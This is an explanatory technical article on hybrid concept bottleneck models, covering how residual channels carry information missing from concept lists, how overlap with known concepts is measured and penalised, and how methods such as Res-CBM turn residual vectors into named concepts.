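# Finding and Naming the Concepts That a Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Model Lacks

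## What is a hybrid concept bottleneck model, and what can its residual channel hold?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that scores an input on a list of named properties, called concepts, and then predicts the label from those scores alone. A hybrid concept bottleneck model adds a second path to the output, called the residual channel, which carries information that the concepts leave out, without naming it. Engineers add the channel because it recovers accuracy. If the task depends on a property that is missing from the list, traces of that property should appear in the channel or in the errors that the model makes without the channel. Some methods use these traces to find missing concepts, name them and add them to the list.

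Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out the modern version of the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their two tasks was identifying birds in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. One function predicted 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from each photograph, and another predicted the species from those attributes. A person can read the attribute scores and correct them. For example, a birder who sees that the model has the beak wrong can change that score, which may change the predicted species. The best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, misidentifying 19.9% of the test birds compared with 17.5%.

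Suppose the list covers only wings and beaks. The ovenbird and the Louisiana waterthrush are both small brown warblers with streaked breasts and similar wings and beaks, so a classifier using only this list could not reliably tell the two birds apart. But the ovenbird lives on the woodland floor and the waterthrush lives beside streams, so adding the concept "found near water" would separate many of their photographs.

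### Why concept lists have gaps

The original design is expensive to annotate because it needs a label for every concept on every training image, and few datasets have those labels. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) found that, on CUB, the original design needed 20 times as many annotations to match a model that learned its concepts separately, after the main network was trained.

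*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) mentions three sources of concept lists that take less work to produce: ConceptNet (a public graph of everyday facts), the 20,000 most common English words, and the language model GPT-3. Each leaves things out. For example, when Yuksekgonul and colleagues queried ConceptNet, they kept five relations (has a, is a, part of, has property, made of), and a habitat does not fit naturally under any of them. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that neither people nor language models can write an exhaustive list in advance, and that selecting concepts without looking at the dataset risks missing important ones.

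Whether a concept list is complete can depend on how the images are labelled. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat CUB's 112 attributes as complete because they predict the species perfectly, and had to cut the list to 22 to create an incomplete version. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, call the same dataset incomplete because they use different labels. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority label, so each species has its own 112-digit code and can be identified with a lookup table. Saralajew and colleagues used the original annotations of individual photographs. Classifiers trained on those annotations alone reached at most 37.5% accuracy, while published bottlenecks exceed 70%. A single crowd worker labelled each photograph,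 so noise explains some of the shortfall, and Saralajew and colleagues do not present 37.5% as a ceiling. The per-image labels are still the better guide to missing concepts, because users look at individual photographs rather than species averages.

### CLIP, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

CLIP has an image network and a text network, which map their inputs into the same vector space. Training pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. After training, the cosine of the angle between an image vector and a phrase vector measures how well the two match. A phrase such as "found near water" can therefore serve as a concept without any labelled images. CLIP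 encodes the phrase, and its vector is compared with that of each photograph. Even an apt name for a concept is of little use if CLIP cannot score it, and CLIP is weaker on specialist vocabulary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that it represents terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma, less reliably.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained directly on the features of a network whose weights stay fixed. It uses no concepts and serves as the black-box reference, because its accuracy shows how well a linear rule can classify from those features. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Shang and colleagues measured 70.0% for a linear probe on CLIP features and 53.8% for a bottleneck with 440 ConceptNet concepts on the same features. The 16-point gap is a first estimate of what the concepts miss, but its size doesn't show what causes it. Researchers also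 train linear classifiers to detect a concept instead of a class. Lee and colleagues repeat a known caution that such a detector may have found only a correlation, and that the network may not use the feature.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a feature vector into parts without using labels. An encoder turns the vector into a long list of activations, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction for each non-zero activation, scaled by that activation. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the amount of activation used. The dictionary usually holds many more directions than the vector has dimensions, so each direction can specialise. The images that activate a direction most show what it responds to. In the bird example, one direction might respond to rippled water. The autoencoder doesn't name these directions, and many may be irrelevant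 to the task because it learns to rebuild features, not to predict species.

### Features, concept bank and scores

Let f be the vector of d features that a fixed network computes from an image. The concept bank W is a matrix with one row for each concept, and each row is itself a vector of length d. With CLIP, the row for "black wing" is the text vector of that phrase. With labelled examples, Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate images that show the concept from images that do not, and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists a simpler recipe, the normalised difference between the mean features of the two groups. The concept scores are then

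c = W·f

and a final layer Ψ_c, usually linear, turns them into a prediction:

ŷ = Ψ_c(W·f)

If Ψ_c multiplies the scores by a matrix A, the prediction equals (AW)·f, up to a constant. The weights for each class are therefore a linear combination of the rows of W, which are the concept vectors, and any part of f at right angles to every row has no effect on the output. A linear probe's weights V have no such restriction. One version of the remainder, meaning whatever the named concepts fail to reproduce, is the part of V outside the span of the concept vectors. For example, if the direction that tracks water lies partly outside the span of the wing and beak vectors, only the probe can use the outside part.

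Shang and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a very long concept list. Once W contains d linearly independent concept directions, the step from f to c is invertible and the bottleneck loses no information, whatever words are on the list. High accuracy from a very long list is therefore weak evidence that the words are the right ones.

### The forms of residual channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that the published variants share one structure. One function computes concepts from the input, another computes side information from the same input, and a third combines the two into a prediction. The variants differ in the form of the side information, and that form determines what a person can inspect.

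The oldest variant places extra, unlabelled dimensions beside the concepts:

ŷ = Ψ([c, r])

*Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the residual channel r as m values that the network learns without concept labels, so a bottleneck of k concepts grows to k + m values. An inspector can look at the images with the highest values in one dimension of r and, if the head is linear, see which species that dimension favours. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) adds 144 such values to the 112 bird attributes, and this reduced the error on CUB from 19.9% to 17.7%. With only 16 extra values the error was 18.3%, so a small channel gave most of the improvement. The model also computed new weights for all concepts on every image, which may account for part of the improvement.

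*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) describes a related design that represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. The extra capacity is then inside the named concepts, so there is no separate residual channel to inspect.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced the hybrid post-hoc model, which adds a direct link from the features to the output:

ŷ = Ψ_c(W·f) + Ψ_r(f)

They fit it in sequence. The concept bank and Ψ_c come first and then stay fixed, after which Ψ_r, a linear layer, learns to make up the difference between the concept-based prediction and the true label. Because the concept part never changes, one can delete Ψ_r afterwards and see how the concepts perform alone. Their results on six image tasks show how much the link recovers:

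| Task | Original model | Concepts only | Concepts plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff, everyday scenes (mean average precision) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB, birds (accuracy) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (area under ROC curve) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions (area under ROC curve) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

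The CIFAR-100 row used a general-purpose bank of 170 visual concepts. When the same researchers replaced it with 527 ConceptNet phrases encoded by CLIP, accuracy from concepts alone rose from 0.520 to 0.600. A better list had taken over part of the work that the residual was doing, which is the hope behind every method that searches for missing concepts. (The new bank was also three times as long, so not all of the gain need come from better-chosen words.)

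Someone inspecting the hybrid post-hoc model can compare its predictions for each image with the link on and off, and can examine the weights of Ψ_r for each class. But those weights form one dense vector per class, in which water, lighting and anything else the link uses are mixed together. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the link mostly changed predictions where the concepts had led to a wrong answer, but they warned that it may dominate when the bottleneck is insufficient. When a user corrects a concept score, the first term of the formula changes but Ψ_r(f) does not. Consistent with this, *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that on datasets where post-hoc models had responded poorly to corrected concepts, adding the link improved accuracy slightly but did not significantly change the response to corrections. Marcou and colleagues address this problem by modelling the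 joint distribution of concepts and residual values, so that correcting a concept also shifts the residual values that correlate with it.

A more compact variant, due to Shang and colleagues, routes the residual through a small set of D learned vectors, the rows of a matrix U:

ŷ = Ψ_c(W·f) + Ψ_r(U·f)

Mathematically, this is the direct link with its rank limited to at most D, because all classes must share the same D directions. This limit makes it easier to inspect. Each row of U also lies in the same space as the concept vectors, so one can find the phrase in CLIP's vocabulary that it most resembles.

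### What the channel may contain

All three channels learn whatever lowers the error on the training labels, which may or may not be a missing concept. In the bird example, the hoped-for result is "found near water", a real property that a person can recognise, that helps to tell the species apart, and that no entry on the list covers.

The channel may instead hold a copy of a concept already on the list, and naming that part of the channel would yield the same concept again. Yuksekgonul and colleagues encountered this when editing their models. In one of their ten scenarios, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and rescaled the remaining weights. Over the ten scenarios, this kind of edit raised accuracy by 9.3 points for the concept-only models and by 5.8 points for the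 hybrids. They attribute the hybrids' smaller gain to information about the deleted concept that remained in the residual.

Sometimes the right concept is on the list but the model scores it badly. Saralajew and colleagues found that models trained on species-wide labels used the bird's head as a proxy for body, wing and tail concepts, even when each score could depend only on a small patch of the image. A residual channel added to such a model can improve accuracy by carrying information from the wing itself. The fix is to train the wing concept better, since adding a new concept would duplicate it.

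A linear final layer creates another kind of gap. Debot and Marra give the example of two concepts where the label is positive if exactly one is present. No weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b can express this. The two positive cases require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, hence w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while the two negative cases require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, hence w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. A residual channel can solve the task by carrying "first without second" and "second without first" as separate values, which the linear layer then adds. The concept list is already complete in this example, so a more flexible final layer, such as a set of logical rules, would also solve the task. In the post-hoc forms, the residual is linear in f, so it can supply such a combination only if the underlying network has already computed it.

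Shortcuts are harder to classify. A network can exploit the background of a photograph, and Koh and colleagues used a dataset called TravelingBirds to test whether bird classifiers withstand a change of background. "Found near water" is a missing concept if the user wants the classifier to consider habitat, but it is a shortcut that will fail elsewhere if the waterthrush photographs happen to come from one photographer who worked at a lake. The channel would contain the same numbers in both cases, so somebody who knows about birds has to decide.

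Some of what the residual channel holds may be noise. In the hybrid post-hoc model on CUB, the channel links 512 network features directly to 200 species, which adds over 100,000 weights. The usual training split has fewer than 5,000 photographs, so these weights could easily fit coincidences in the training data.

Of these possibilities, only a genuinely missing concept calls for a new entry on the list. A residual channel that carries little information does not prove that the list is complete, because the named scores can carry extra information too. This is called leakage, which means that a score or channel contains task information beyond what its label stands for. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using data that contained neither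 fours nor fives. A second network then predicted from the two scores alone whether a digit was odd or even, and was right 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Similarly, a beak score might carry evidence of water that never shows up in the residual.

### From remainder to new concept

The search methods differ a good deal in technique, but most of them go through the same four steps.

1. Isolate the remainder. One option is to take the true label minus the probability that the concepts assign to it. If the bird model gives a waterthrush photograph a probability of 0.5 for each of the two warblers, the remainder is +0.5 for waterthrush and −0.5 for ovenbird. Other options are the output of a trained residual channel, or the part of a linear probe's weights that the concept vectors cannot reproduce.
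2. Propose a candidate that accounts for some of that remainder. It can be a learned direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or a phrase from a candidate bank, which is a larger list of words held in reserve. A good candidate for the bird model scores high on the photographs where "waterthrush" came out too low.
3. Name it. A phrase from a candidate bank brings its name along. A bare direction needs one, either from the nearest phrase in CLIP's space or from a person or a multimodal language model that looks at the images with the highest scores.
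4. Add the new concept to W and retrain the final layer, together with the residual channel if there is one. Then measure the remainder again and repeat.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) follows a similar order of steps but has no residual channel. It extracts concepts from a network's features, uses a multimodal language model to summarise and score them, selects some, and trains a linear layer on image features rebuilt from the selection. This describes the whole feature vector, including concepts that an existing list may already cover, such as wings and beaks. Starting from the residual limits the search to what the existing list doesn't explain, but the search may instead find one of the other things that collect there.

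## Does the residual hold missing concepts or copies of known ones?

A residual channel can hold copies of listed concepts as well as missing ones, and a search that finds a copy only turns up a concept already on the list. Copies can also make a missing concept harder to find. For example, if water is missing from the list and wings are on it, faint traces of water may be hidden among much stronger traces of wings. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, call this duplication concept-residual overlap, and found a significant amount of it in standard hybrid models on five image datasets.

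### How training divides the work

Joint training adjusts the concept path and the residual channel at the same time, to lower one label error. Suppose that the label is a number y = c + m, where c is a known concept and m is a missing one. In the bird example, c could be "long legs", m could be "found near water", and y could be a score for a group of wading birds. Suppose also that the residual channel can compute any mixture of c and m from the photograph. Then for any number t,

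y = (1 − t)·c + (t·c + m)

where the first term comes from the concept path and the bracket comes from the residual channel. Every value of t fits the label perfectly. At t = 0 the residual channel holds exactly the missing concept. At t = 1 it holds both concepts and the final layer ignores the listed one. The label error is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on incidental things such as starting weights and learning rates. The concept scores can stay accurate throughout, because a separate loss trains them, so accurate scores don't show that the model uses them.

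The alternative is to train in sequence, concepts first and residual second, as in the hybrid post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Shang and colleagues also train in two passes. Let c and m both have mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.6, since long-legged birds are often found near water. The least-squares slope of y on c is the covariance of y and c divided by the variance of c, which is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The remainder is

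y − 1.6c = m − 0.6c

This is the split at t = −0.6. The remainder has zero correlation with c, so it contains no linear copy of the known concept. But the fit attributes 1.6 to c, which contributes only 1.0 to the label. The extra 0.6 is the part of "found near water" that leg length predicts.

For a general correlation ρ, the slope is 1 + ρ, the remainder has variance 1 − ρ², and its correlation with m is √(1 − ρ²).

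| Correlation of c and m | Slope on c | Variance of remainder | Share of label variance left | Correlation of remainder with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 5% | 0.44 |

In the last row, the concept list lacks one of the two concepts that determine the label, yet the remaining concept explains 95% of the label's variance. Someone who saw that percentage would probably call the list complete, and would discover the missing concept only from data in which leg length and habitat are less correlated. Real labels are also noisy, and adding independent noise of variance one to y lowers the correlation between the remainder and the missing concept to 0.50 in the second row and 0.17 in the third.

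The remainder can also suggest a misleading name. Since it equals m − 0.6c, it is highest for birds that are near water and have short legs, such as ducks. A candidate phrase whose score behaves like m − c, such as "short-legged water bird", has a correlation of 0.89 with the remainder, compared with 0.80 for the missing concept itself. At ρ = 0.9, the correlations are 0.97 and 0.44. One remedy is to subtract the part that c predicts from each candidate's score before comparing it with the remainder. Both candidates then match the remainder perfectly. A linear final layer that already has c can make the same predictions with either one, so a person can choose the plainer phrase.

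Part of a badly scored concept also stays in the remainder, because training in sequence removes only what the concept *scores* can explain. Suppose the detector for long legs adds noise of variance 0.25 to the true value of c. With ρ = 0.6, the remainder then has a correlation of 0.30 with long legs, although that concept is on the list.

### Penalties that keep the two parts separate

Joint training can reach the same split if it penalizes overlap. In the example, the residual t·c + m has a covariance of t + 0.6 with c, which is zero when t = −0.6, as before. The published penalties measure different kinds of overlap.

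Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, used an early geometric version. They placed a concept layer inside image generators, with one vector wᵢ for each of k known concepts and one further vector wₖ₊₁ for everything else that the image needs. Their orthogonality loss for an image is the average size of the cosine between the extra vector and each concept vector:

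L_orth = (1/k) · Σᵢ |cos(wᵢ, wₖ₊₁)|

They used the orthogonality loss so that switching a concept on would change the picture, which may not happen if the extra vector is only a transformation of the known concepts. To test this, they generated images in which a classifier found a concept absent, switched the concept on, and measured how often the classifier then found it. For a generative adversarial network (a generator that learns by trying to fool a second network), the rate was 25.6% with the loss and 19.9% without it. Deleting the extra vector reduced the rate to 16.5% and badly damaged image quality, so the generator did need the vector to represent content outside the listed concepts.

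But vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. If the concept vector for an image is (c, 0) and the extra vector is (0, c), their cosine is zero even though the extra vector only repeats c. Ismail and colleagues list leakage as a limitation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) later applied the division into known and unknown parts to language models, and reports that the two parts separate more cleanly as training compute grows. The developers made these measurements on their own models.

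*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) compares three methods for detecting overlap across many images. The last layer of an image network outputs concept scores and up to 64 residual values. During training, a separate final layer receives the true concept labels, and the label error adjusts only the residual and this final layer. This keeps label information out of the concept scores, but it doesn't determine the value of t, because the residual and the final layer still train together.

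One of the three methods is whitening, which rescales and rotates the concept and residual values in each batch of images so that all of them become uncorrelated with each other. Zabounidis and colleagues apply it only partially, because full whitening can destabilise training. Another is a decorrelation loss, which computes the matrix of covariances between concepts and residual values and penalises the squares of its entries. (As printed, the formula skips the entries that pair the first concept with the first residual value, the second with the second, and so on. That exemption makes sense for a matrix that compares variables with themselves, but here it would leave a path for copies, unless it is just a slip in the notation.)

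Both methods measure only linear dependence. Suppose two concepts are each present in half the images, independently, and a residual value is 1 when exactly one of them is present. The residual value has zero correlation with either concept, although the two together determine it completely. The remaining method therefore penalises the mutual information between the concepts and the residual, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero only if they are independent. An auxiliary network learns to predict the residual from the concepts. The penalty is the average log-probability that this network gives to the true pairs, minus the average for pairs shuffled between images. If the concepts do not help predict the residual, the penalty is about zero.

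To find out what each path carries, Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the trained models' concepts with the true ones, then with those of a randomly chosen image, and then replaced the residual with a random one. Their clearest test used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five. The concepts were the 20 groups, so the missing information is which of a group's five classes an image shows. The table gives accuracy in percent.

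| Model on CIFAR-100 | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| Residual, no separation | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| Residual, decorrelation loss | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
| Residual, whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| Residual, mutual information | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

All four residual models reach 60%, so ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Without separation, giving the model the wrong group lowers accuracy by one percentage point, so the residual must contain the group as well as the class within it. The two linear methods do no better. With the mutual information penalty, accuracy under random concepts falls to 8%. A residual that held only which of the group's five classes was correct would score about 4%, since a random group is right one time in 20 and the model is right 83% of the time when it has the correct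 group. The residual therefore still holds a little information about the group. With a random residual, the same model scores 11%, which equals the score of the concepts alone, as expected if the concepts and the residual hold different information.

Supplying random concepts can reveal copying that supplying the true concepts misses. On CUB with species-wide labels, the whitened model and the mutual information model both reach 96% when given the true concepts. With random concepts, the whitened model still scores 60%, while the mutual information model scores 19%. Testing with only the true concepts would have made the two models look equally reliant on the concept list.

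Separating the residual from the concepts reduces accuracy on some tasks. Compared with an unpenalised residual, the mutual information penalty lowers unaided accuracy from 79% to 76% on CUB and from 72% to 67% on grading arthritis in knee X-rays. These losses are small, but the one on knees cancels the benefit of having a residual, because the concepts alone reach 69%. Zabounidis and colleagues (2026), however, report in their abstract that their mutual information method restores reliance on concepts without sacrificing predictive performance, on a wider set of data that also includes faces and animals.

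When the concept labels are poor, the residual tends to take over the whole task. With CUB's original annotations of individual photographs, the concepts-only model scores 47% using its own predicted concepts but 37% using the "true" ones, presumably because its predictions smooth out some of the annotators' errors. The 37% is close to the best result that Saralajew and colleagues obtained from these annotations. An unpenalised residual model scores 76%, and 74% with random concepts, so its residual channel is a nearly complete bird classifier. Someone searching that channel for missing concepts would also find known ones, such as beaks and wings. Even the mutual information model scores 54% with random concepts.

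The size of the residual channel also matters. On CIFAR-100, the unpenalised model's accuracy with true concepts peaks at about two residual values and declines as more are added, while the mutual information model keeps improving. A small channel has less room for copies, but also less room for missing concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues also tested which measure of overlap predicts accuracy with true concepts. For CIFAR-100 models with 16 residual values, estimated mutual information accounts for 86% of the variation in that accuracy and linear correlation for 3%. This difference may be exaggerated, because one of the few methods compared was trained to minimise the same mutual information estimate and differs sharply from the rest. It is still consistent with the table, where linear decorrelation left the copies in place.

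### A residual that moves when a concept is corrected

The methods so far treat dependence between concepts and residual as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, questions whether leakage is always undesirable. As Marcou and colleagues summarise the argument, leakage is benign if it keeps extra task information while corrections to concepts still work. Marcou and colleagues' own model, the residual stochastic concept bottleneck model, uses the dependence. They want residual values that depend on the concepts without being redundant with them, so that correcting a concept can also update the residual.

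For each image, the model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over concept scores z_c and residual scores z_r. It has means μ_c and μ_r and a covariance matrix with blocks Σ_cc (among concepts), Σ_rr (among residual values) and Σ_rc (between the two). When a user sets all the concept scores to corrected values z_c*, the residual follows the standard rule for conditioning a Gaussian:

z_r | z_c* ~ N( μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c* − μ_c), Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr )

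Suppose a concept and a residual value each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If the user raises the concept score from −1 to +1, the expected residual rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.64. The earlier example also gave 0.64, because conditioning and regression are the same calculation. Training in sequence subtracts the predictable part of the missing concept from the residual, while the Gaussian model keeps that part in the residual and adjusts it when the concept changes.

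Because Marcou and colleagues train the two paths jointly, they also have to keep the model from relying too heavily on the residual. They replace every concept with its true value, draw the residual from the conditional distribution above, and add a loss that penalises the resulting label error, so the model has to predict well from corrected concepts. They tested it on CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts, and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 9 of 85 concepts. The table gives accuracy in percent before any correction, except in the second row, which uses true concept labels.

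| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier on true concept labels | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Stochastic bottleneck, no residual | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic model, no correction loss | 64.4 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic model, with correction loss | 68.2 | 91.8 |

The residual recovers 19 points on birds and 23 on animals. When all 22 bird concepts are correct, accuracy passes 90%, which is more than the true concepts achieve alone, so the residual must be adding information beyond those concepts. The correction loss matters most when the residual is large. Without this loss, correcting the concepts leaves accuracy almost unchanged in a model with 500 residual values, but with it, models with 20 and 500 values respond to corrections about equally well.

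These experiments don't show how much of the response comes from the Gaussian update, because Marcou and colleagues compare models with and without the correction loss but none that keeps the loss and holds the residual fixed. They also point out that the update may do little, since it uses the covariance that the model predicts within a single photograph. That covariance can be close to zero even when long legs and water go together across the dataset, because the predicted means of both can rise on the same photographs. They also did not test wrong concepts. On CUB, Zabounidis and colleagues found that tests with only true concepts could not distinguish a residual full of copies from a much cleaner one, so a good response to corrections does not show how much copying remains.

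### Discovery and correction

If a user corrects the wading-bird example by raising c one unit and the residual stays the same, the prediction changes by 1 − t. At t = 1 it doesn't change, which is the failure Marcou and colleagues saw with 500 values. After sequential training it changes by 1.6, with 1.0 for long legs and 0.6 for the water that usually accompanies them. The Gaussian model also gives 1.6 if the correlation within the photograph is 0.6.

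The two designs differ when the photograph already shows clearly whether there is water. Suppose a lake is clearly visible but tall grass hides the bird's legs. Learning that the legs are long adds no information about the lake, so the right change is 1.0, and the sequential model's change is too large. The Gaussian model can predict a covariance near zero for this photograph and a larger one for a photograph with a blurred background. This makes it the better design for correction if it learns those covariances well.

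Finding missing concepts requires a residual that excludes what the listed concepts already explain, so fitting those concepts first is the safer starting point. However, a missing concept that correlates with the listed ones then leaves only a weak trace in the residual. A mutual information penalty also removes nonlinear copies of listed concepts, but enforcing full independence could harm the search. In CIFAR-100, "has yellow petals" is a sensible missing concept because it separates sunflowers from most other flowers. It also depends heavily on the group, since beavers and whales don't have petals, so a strict penalty counts it as overlap. A residual that fully satisfied the penalty could instead use an arbitrary code that nobody could name, in which the same value means "beaver" among aquatic mammals and "orchid" among flowers. This code would still score well on every test in the CIFAR-100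 table.

Some dependence may even help with naming. Marcou and colleagues plotted the covariances between residual values and concepts for two animal photographs, and the patterns differed between residual values and between photographs. A value that rises with "flippers" and "hairless" and falls with "paws" might stand for life in the sea. They left such interpretations to future work. They had labels for the 90 bird attributes they removed, so they could have checked directly whether the 20 residual values matched the missing attributes, but their experiments measured only accuracy and response to corrections.

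## How can learned residual vectors be turned into words?

A residual channel may carry exactly the right information, but only as numbers. In 2024, Shang and colleagues proposed a way to turn those numbers into words. Their incremental residual concept bottleneck model, or Res-CBM, first learns a small set of residual vectors. It then replaces them one at a time until no unnamed vector is left, training each new vector with a loss term that pulls it towards the vectors of real words.

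### The base bank and the candidate bank

The method starts with a base bank of concepts and draws new ones from a candidate bank. Shang and colleagues took the candidates from scene graphs, which record the objects in a photograph, their attributes and the relationships between them. They kept the nouns and adjectives because they wanted words that name one simple property and that CLIP can recognise. They rejected "amphibians" as too hard for CLIP to judge, and "small, black insect with six legs" as needlessly long, since a model can combine "small", "black", "insect" and "leg".

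This choice excludes relationships such as "found near water" from the candidates, although "water" is still allowed. That may be good enough for the two warblers, but a duck flying over a lake and a duck standing beside one would get much the same score.

The base bank combines a general-purpose concept library with the words that ConceptNet links to the class names, and keeps only those that also appear among the candidates. In the supplement, Shang and colleagues give the bank's size for each of 11 datasets. Nine of the banks have between 162 and 242 words, although their subjects range from food to hairstyles, so most of the words are probably general ones that all the banks share. The CUB bank has 177 words, so it must contain few that are specific to birds.

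### Training the residual vectors

The model is the compact hybrid, ŷ = Ψ_c(W·f) + Ψ_r(U·f), and the D rows of U start as random vectors. Each batch of photographs goes through the model twice. On the first pass the model predicts from the named concepts alone, and training adjusts only Ψ_c, to lower

L(Ψ_c(W·f), y) + λ·Ω(Ψ_c)

Here L is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability. Ω measures the complexity of the classifier, and λ sets how much that complexity counts. On the second pass Ψ_c stays fixed, and training adjusts U and Ψ_r to lower

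L(Ψ_c(W·f) + Ψ_r(U·f), y) + λ·Ω(Ψ_r)

No signal from the residual reaches Ψ_c, so the result is close to that of sequential training. Shang and colleagues also replace raw projections with cosines and rescale every score to mean zero and variance one, which keeps extreme residual values from dominating.

The warblers show what a row of U learns. Leaving the rescaling aside, one training step on a photograph changes a residual vector u in proportion to

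Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)·bₖ·f

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and bₖ is the weight of u's score for that class. Suppose again that the concepts give each warbler a probability of 0.5, and that bₖ is +1 for waterthrush and −1 for ovenbird. A waterthrush photograph then contributes 0.5·f + 0.5·f = f, and an ovenbird photograph contributes −f. Over many photographs, u moves towards the average waterthrush features minus the average ovenbird features. This resembles the difference-of-means recipe for a concept vector, except that the two groups are species, not photographs with and without water. The vector therefore picks up everything that differs between the two sets of photographs, such as water, lighting and the photographers' habits.

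Looking up the nearest word for each row of U would not be a reliable way to name the contents. If B is the weight matrix of Ψ_r and R is any invertible D × D matrix, then

B·U·f = (B·R⁻¹)·(R·U)·f

so the rows of R·U, with adjusted weights, give exactly the same predictions as the rows of U. One trained model might have a row for water and a row for dense leaves, while an equally accurate one has a row for their sum and a row for their difference. The penalty Ω may favour some of these versions over others, but it contains nothing about words. Only the space that the rows span is fixed by the predictions, so finding words in it takes a further step.

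### The conversion loop

After training U, Shang and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Delete one residual vector and its class weights.
2. Create a new vector v, equal to the average of the base bank's vectors plus some noise, and place it on the concept side of the model. Its weight for each class starts as the cosine between v and the text vector of the class name.
3. Train with two passes per batch. The first adjusts v, its weights and Ψ_c. The second holds all of these fixed and adjusts the remaining residual vectors and their weights.
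4. Keep v in the concept bank and return to step 1, until no residual vector remains.

With Ψ_d for the weights of the new score, the first pass lowers

L(Ψ_c(W·f) + Ψ_d(v·f), y) + α·L_sim + λ·Ω(Ψ_c, Ψ_d)

The cross-entropy term rewards a vector that corrects the mistakes of the existing concepts. The last term keeps the classifier simple, as before. The middle term, the similarity loss, supplies the connection to language. It takes the cosine between v and every word in the candidate bank, keeps the M largest, and subtracts their average from one:

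L_sim = 1 − (1/M)·Σ (the M largest cosines)

This loss is low when v lies close to several candidate words. The weight α sets how strongly it counts against accuracy.

When only the nearest word was used (M = 1), the vector tended to settle on the first word it approached, even if another word would have served the classifier better. When M was large, the vector swung between words, and both accuracy and similarity fell. Shang and colleagues chose M = 5, which gives the labels some influence over which nearby word the vector approaches. They tested this with 10 residual vectors and α = 0.1.

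A middle value also worked best for α, in this case 0.1. When α was very small, the new vectors resembled no candidate word and accuracy was lower. When α was large, training reduced the similarity loss by moving v toward a word that was easy to match rather than a useful one.

Shang and colleagues also tested how many residual vectors to start with. They attached the vectors to Label-free CBM, an existing model whose concepts come from the language model GPT-3, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gains levelled off at around 15 vectors. For their own models, they used 10 on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on CUB.

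### Accuracy with the new concepts

The table compares the finished model with others that use the same version of CLIP. LaBo selects its concepts from descriptions that a language model writes for each class. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Concepts | CIFAR-100 | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.58 | – | 69.95 | – |
| Post-hoc model, ConceptNet words | 80.44 | 175 | 53.79 | 440 |
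| Hybrid post-hoc model | 87.57 | 175 | 66.83 | 440 |
| Label-free CBM | 86.77 | 143 | 67.45 | 892 |
| LaBo, largest version tested | 87.52 | 300 | 67.36 | 2,000 |
| Res-CBM | 88.03 | 237 + 10 | 67.91 | 372 + 15 |

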